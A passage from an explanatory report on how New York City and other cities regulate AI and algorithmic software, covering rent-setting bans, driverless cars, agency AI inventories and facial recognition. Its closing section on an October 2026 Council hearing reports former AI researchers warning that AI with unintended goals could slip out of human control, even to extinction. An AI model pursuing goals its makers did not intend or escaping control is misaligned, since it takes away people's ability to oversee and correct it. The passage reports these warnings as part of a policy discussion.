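Rulemaking is slower, but it tells businesses in advance what they may not do, and public comments can correct an agency's mistakes, as Uber's and Lyft's comments did when the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) rewrote its pay rule. Under the UNCAP Act, a company might first learn from a lawsuit that DCWP considered its chatbot unconscionable. Courts would then have to define the term case by case, which could take longer than writing a rule. The act is most useful against conduct that is obviously abusive and too new for any rule to cover.

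Mamdani's other proposal, the POWER Act, is also pending. *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced it on October 6. It would let residents and non-profit groups, including tenants' unions, sue companies over unfair and abusive practices, according to *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani's Power Act* (Hagen-Smith, 2026), a statement from an advocacy group that supports it. That would make the city less dependent on an understaffed agency. Non-profits would probably make more difference than individuals in cases about software, because they can test a product many times and compare the results, while one customer sees only their own.

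### Rent-setting software

Several American cities have banned landlords from using software that uses competitors' data to set rents. A landlord supplies details of each flat and its lease, and the software recommends a rent. RealPage, the best-known vendor, used private data from competing landlords, and critics argue that this let the landlords raise rents together without speaking to one another. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024, and others followed, including Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Berkeley.

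RealPage sued Berkeley in federal court in April 2025, arguing that the First Amendment protects rent recommendations as speech. Berkeley postponed its ban before any court had ruled on the argument. The booking sites had lost a similar free-speech claim against Santa Monica because the court treated processing a booking as conduct, not speech. That precedent is of limited help to a city like Berkeley, since recommending a rent is more like giving advice than taking a booking.

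State and federal governments soon went further. New York State passed a law in October 2025 against landlords using pricing software to collude. The following month, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement of a lawsuit the US Justice Department had filed in 2024. The settlement limits how RealPage uses landlords' private data and applies to its product nationwide, while Berkeley's ban could only have stopped landlords in Berkeley from using it.

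### Driverless cars

California cities have even less control over driverless cars, because state agencies issue all the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run the cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines.

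That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. San Francisco could collect incident reports and lobby the state, but it had no permit of its own to withdraw. New York City, by contrast, licenses Uber directly.

### The city's own tools

A city has far more authority over its own departments than over companies. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires New York City agencies to report every year the algorithmic tools they use to make decisions that materially affect the public, and the city publishes the results. Each entry includes the tool's purpose and the data it uses.

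The city's technology office said its March 2026 report documented a "record number" of tools, but its statement gave no figure. A longer list could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting it more fully. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose staff also criticised DCWP's enforcement of the bias-audit law, found that the city has no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to identify their own tools, so when an agency reports none, outsiders can't tell whether it has none or has failed to report them. They face the same doubt when an employer posts no bias audit.

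DiNapoli first audited the city's oversight of AI in 2023. He examined a sample of agencies that included the police and the Department of Education, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. But agencies could still choose whether to have the risks of their tools assessed, standards varied across the city, and residents had no formal way to raise concerns. DiNapoli also found that New York State has no effective framework for its own agencies' use of AI.

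The Council had already tried to fix some of these problems. In November 2025 it approved a package of bills that created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability and required standards for the city's AI (New York City Council, 2025). The office will analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. The deadline for setting it up was June 2026. Late that summer, City Hall said the budget included six posts for the office, but it had not announced the office's opening. Another law requires the technology department to study how AI affects the hiring and work of the city's own employees (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 1066*, 2024).

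Unlike with DoorDash or Airbnb, no company is suing to stop the city from taking a full inventory, and the city does not need new legal powers to question its own departments. The delays come from staffing and priorities. An outside check would probably help most. The city could compare what agencies report with the software they buy, though this would miss free tools and AI features that vendors add to existing products.

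### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco barred its police and most other city departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. A ban is easier to check than an inventory, because any use of the software violates it.

The police still got around the ban by asking police forces outside the city, which the ban does not cover, to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since 2019, though none of the searches produced a match. In Austin, which adopted a similar ban in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. Five known requests in about five years suggest that San Francisco's ban stopped routine use, but the true number could be higher, since officers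 have little reason to record a request that breaks the rules.

### Who thinks cities should oversee AI

In 2020 Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane used the term "AI localism" for local governments' efforts to govern AI within their borders. They argued that cities could fill gaps left by national governments and fit their rules to local conditions. New York's pay rules support this, since the TLC could draw on detailed knowledge of how the city's drivers work. But the bias-audit law shows that a city can also act early without understanding the software or having the staff to check it.

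City officials mostly justify acting by saying that the federal government does too little. Levine told the Council in June that it was "asleep at the wheel" on pricing, and Mamdani has said that it is not doing enough to regulate AI. The New York City Public Advocate argues that the city should set rules now because it has become a centre of the AI industry, with more than 2,000 start-ups. That is a reason to regulate, but the city gains little control over how a company builds its models just because the company has offices there.

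Industry groups argue that cities should not regulate at all. NetChoice warns that a "city-by-city patchwork" would confuse businesses. That complaint is reasonable for rules that define the same practice differently, such as the city and state pricing bans. It is weaker for the chatbot rule, because a company that lets customers in one city reach a person can do so in every city.

### The hearing on frontier AI

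On October 5, 2026, the Council went well beyond consumer products and held a hearing on AI that the city called the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Representatives of major technology companies, union leaders and former employees of AI companies appeared.

The former employees talked mostly about frontier models, AI companies' most capable systems. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September, said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could lead to human extinction. According to The Chief, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Council that AI with goals its makers did not intend could be a greater threat than China's rapid progress. Levine, who also spoke, had stressed strengthening the city's ability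 to challenge technology companies in a speech the week before.

The city has no practical way to deal with the danger Coxon described. DCWP can fine a company whose chatbot misleads a customer in Brooklyn, but the company may have trained the model in another state or country. The city does not license training, has no inspectors inside AI companies and has no power to stop them from training a model. Even if the Council required safety tests for models sold in New York, the city would need experts to evaluate the results, and a developer could respond by withdrawing its product, as Uber and Lyft did in Austin.

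The city can still refuse to buy a model for its own agencies, or limit what they use it for. Doing so would protect the residents those agencies serve, and a large customer might persuade a developer to provide more safety information. But the developer could keep training the model and selling it to other customers.
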